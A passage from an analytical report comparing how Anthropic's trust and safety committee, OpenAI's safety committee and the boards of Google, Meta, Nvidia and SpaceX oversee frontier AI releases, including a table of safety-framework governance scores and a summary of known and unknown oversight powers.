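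Managers also have some influence over who joins, because trustees must consider the views of the company's directors and chief executive when choosing a successor. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, trustees serve one-year terms so that their fellow trustees, rather than managers, can regularly reassess them.

#### What trustees can see

The same article, written in 2023 by lawyers who had helped Anthropic design the trust, describes fairly strong information rights. Trustees can request any information or resources that are reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse a request if, for example, it would expose customers' confidential information or cost far more than it was worth. Trustees also receive advance notice of certain major corporate actions.

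Under Anthropic's May 2025 safety policy, trustees began routinely receiving reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, along with the company's decision to deploy it, before deployment. This gave them a chance to object in time, but whether they could do so effectively would depend on how many days they had and whether anyone helped them check the results.

#### The safety and risk committee

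Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported in October that its members were Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan is a physician and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Liddell was finance chief of Microsoft, then of General Motors, and later a White House official. Neither is a specialist in machine learning or computer security.

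Narasimhan's experience in the drug industry is relevant. Anthropic credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, so he has spent years dealing with regulators and outside monitors who could stop his products. He has also chaired the American drug industry's main lobby group, which may have left him sceptical of some of the demands that regulators and monitors make. He also has a full-time job running Novartis. He would probably meet the European limit on how many board seats a bank director can hold, but that limit doesn't guarantee enough time to read a long safety report before each release.

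A committee of two is too small, because one member decides alone if the other has to step aside, and there is no majority if they disagree. Novartis is a drug company and so a likely customer for Anthropic's models, and the committee ought to know how much, if anything, Novartis pays Anthropic.

The trust's control over most of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. She is the company's president, the chair of its board and the chief executive's sister, so she would fail a normal independence test on at least two grounds. The exemption rests on the assumption that a controlling shareholder will look after its own interests, but Anthropic's controlling body is a trust that has struggled to fill its seats.

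### Whether the trust has real power

Soon after Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, critics began to argue it might be powerless. The trust agreement was not public, trustees had appointed few or no directors, and a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last provision a "failsafe" for an experimental structure, but the critics thought it let investors abolish the trust as soon as it cost them money.

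Some of this criticism is out of date. Anthropic had promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, and the trust's appointees first held a majority in April 2026, when Narasimhan joined. Three of the four current trustees joined after the founding group, so the objection that the company picked the trustees itself is now somewhat weaker. The share structure also protects the trust from outside investors, who can no longer outvote the founders.

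The danger now comes from the people the trust is supposed to check. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting Anthropic's founders and employees overrule the trust if they vote together. Two of those founders run the company. Employees will often own valuable shares, and may believe in a product they have spent a year building. A similar alliance, between a popular chief executive and his staff, reversed the OpenAI board's decision in 2023 without having a formal vote.

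Under the pre-sale rules that loops examined, nobody could convert the trust's special stock into ordinary shares without the trustees' consent, so any way to override them had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reports that the trust can also block important company decisions. But the prospectus gives the trust's stock no vote on general shareholder matters, and there is no sign that the decisions it can block include the release of a model.

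Replacing directors is a slow and drastic way to block a decision. The trustees would have to find up to four people willing to join during a dispute, and the new directors would then have to overrule or dismiss a chief executive whose family and co-founders control most of the other votes. The threat of replacement could still influence managers if they believed the trustees would carry it out. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, described the arrangement to Stokel-Walker as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

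Frazier also saw no explicit requirement in the prospectus that the board approve the release of a dangerous model. Under the May 2025 policy, the chief executive and another manager, the responsible scaling officer, made the decision and shared it with the board and the trust. The directors could presumably have ordered them to stop, as any board can, but they would have had to take the initiative against managers who had already decided.

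Also, nobody outside the company clearly has the job of enforcing the trust's duties. According to the 2023 account, the company and large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust. OpenAI, by contrast, has to answer to two attorneys general, who don't depend on its share price rising.

### The policy change and the training delay

One of Anthropic's decisions in 2026 shows how hard it is to detect an overseer's influence. In February the company dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. The policy then in force required the company to consult the trust about changes and get the board's approval for them. If Anthropic followed its rules, the board approved the new policy after the trustees had given their views.

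Outsiders can't tell from a formal vote whether anyone objected or won a concession. The timing also matters, because directors chosen by the trust did not become a majority until two months later. Anthropic published detailed reasons for the change, but outsiders would have learned more about whether the trust was working from a statement by the trustees.

In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay is evidence of his caution, and the trustees may have encouraged it, but it shows little about what they could do if he wanted to go faster. The best evidence of an overseer's power would be a delay that managers had opposed.

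### The same faulty test at both companies

The earlier example, in which engineers tested a filter on the same requests they used to build it, helps compare the two systems.

At OpenAI, Kolter or Christiano would very probably ask where the requests came from, even if the briefing left that out. The committee could then order a new test and halt the release until the test was done, but it would have to act before the launch. It would also need at least one company director's vote, assuming three of its five members still sit on the company's board.

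Anthropic's overseers might find the flaw as well. Drug developers know that a pattern found in one group of patients has to be confirmed in another, so Narasimhan could recognise a filter test that skipped this step. Stubbs might too, if the trust still receives the safeguards report. They could raise the problem with Dario Amodei, but if he decided to launch anyway, they would need a majority of the board to stop him.

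OpenAI's committee is better equipped to stop a release, mainly because it has more relevant expertise and an explicit power to do so, but Anthropic's trustees have fewer financial reasons to hesitate. An overseer with the committee's powers and the trustees' freedom from financial ties would be better than either.

### How the companies' safety frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of board oversight. They scored the published safety policies of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One researcher scored the policies on the governance criteria, and two others reviewed those scores. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

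| Company | Board risk committee | Oversight body besides the board | Internal audit | Risk governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% | 49% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Meta | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Nvidia | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 23% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 0% | 10% | 16% |

The median risk governance score across all 12 companies was 20%. A company that copied the best practice from each of the others would score 75%. The gap between these two scores is much bigger than in the more technical parts of the study. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could adopt the risk committees and internal auditors that older industries use, while good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. If they are right, governance is one of the easiest areas for a company to improve.

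The scores measure published commitments, so a company with good private arrangements but a short public document would score badly. Naver, a South Korean internet company, matched OpenAI's 90% largely because its policy gives final decisions to the board or its risk committee. The score does not depend on whether the committee's members understand AI or own shares.

The study has conflicts of interest of its own, which it partly discloses. SaferAI, the researchers' organisation, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall. The study's criteria come from the risk management scheme by Campos and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the study. The researchers were therefore marking companies against their own idea of good practice, though they published the reasons for every score so that others can check them.

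Anthropic's results are also old. Stelling and colleagues scored its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026, and gave it a low mark for board oversight because the policy named no risk committee. The company now has one, but it has only two members and would hardly deserve a high mark for quality. OpenAI's score predates its agreements with the attorneys general.

All 12 companies scored 0% on whether they would let outside evaluators publish findings without interference. Anthropic decided what to redact even under its later agreement with METR.

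### Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX

The other four signatories of the Accord start from weaker published commitments. Google DeepMind's framework referred to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. The company also has an internal safety council led by co-founder Shane Legg, but it is a group of managers and researchers rather than an overseer. Meta's framework assigned decisions to a leadership team. Nvidia's described risk staff with the authority to intervene, and did well on safety drills and other habits that keep engineers alert to danger. None of these arrangements replaces a committee of outside directors.

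xAI, now part of SpaceX, weakened its commitment to outside checks in 2025. In February of that year its draft framework promised that external teams would test its safeguards. By August it said only that xAI might show such teams unredacted versions of its publications. An outside auditor hired under the Accord would have to restore some of what xAI removed.

If these companies fill their committees from their existing boards, they will have some scientists to choose from. In 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent company, had the computer scientist John Hennessy and the Nobel-winning chemist Frances Arnold as directors. Nvidia had Persis Drell, a physicist who had run a national accelerator laboratory, and the former astronaut Ellen Ochoa. All of them could learn to read a safety report critically, but computer security and AI evaluation require separate skills.

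Stakes in rivals create an unusual conflict of interest. Google owns part of Anthropic, and Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI while selling chips to most of the industry. A Google director who delays a Google model may help Anthropic, and Google's shares in Anthropic would then offset part of what the delay costs. An Nvidia director has the opposite incentive, because stricter safety standards across the industry could reduce demand for the chips that earn most of Nvidia's money. At Meta, Marc Andreessen was a director in 2025 while his venture capital firm had investments in OpenAI and xAI. He shouldn't sit on a committee that decides when Meta can compete with those companies.

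Who can remove committee members matters as much as the members' backgrounds. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, Elon Musk controls SpaceX, and in 2025 Google's two founders held just over half the votes at Alphabet. A director who blocks an important model at one of these companies could lose their seat at the next annual election. Nvidia has no controlling shareholder, so its directors are less exposed to removal by any one person. Meta could extend the two-thirds rule that protects its privacy committee to its AI committee without waiting for a regulator.

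### What is known and unknown

An unknown in the table may be something that a company has already settled in private.

| Body | Competence | Conflicts | Information | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Machine learning, security and law. **Unknown:** whether all the 2024 members remain | Overlap with the company's board. **Unknown:** members' shareholdings | The chair gets the company board's safety information. **Unknown:** access to raw results, own staff | Can halt a release. **Unknown:** whether it ever has, and what it did about the 2026 incidents |
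| Anthropic's trust | Health, national security, economics and physics; no AI safety researcher | No shares, but one trustee became an executive. **Unknown:** any cooling-off rule | Broad right to request information in 2023. **Unknown:** the current terms | Can replace four of seven directors. **Unknown:** the exact vote needed to overrule it |
| Anthropic's safety and risk committee | Medicine, finance and government | **Unknown:** members' shareholdings, any business with Novartis | **Unknown** | No explicit rule that the board must approve a release. **Unknown:** the committee's own powers |
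| Google's committee under the Accord | **Unknown:** members | Google owns part of Anthropic; the founders held most votes in 2025 | **Unknown** | **Unknown** |
| Meta's committee under the Accord | **Unknown:** members | Zuckerberg controls most votes | **Unknown** | **Unknown** |
| Nvidia's committee under the Accord | **Unknown:** members | Nvidia invests in and sells chips to other developers | **Unknown** | **Unknown** |
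| SpaceX's committee under the Accord | **Unknown:** members | Musk controls the company | **Unknown** | **Unknown** |
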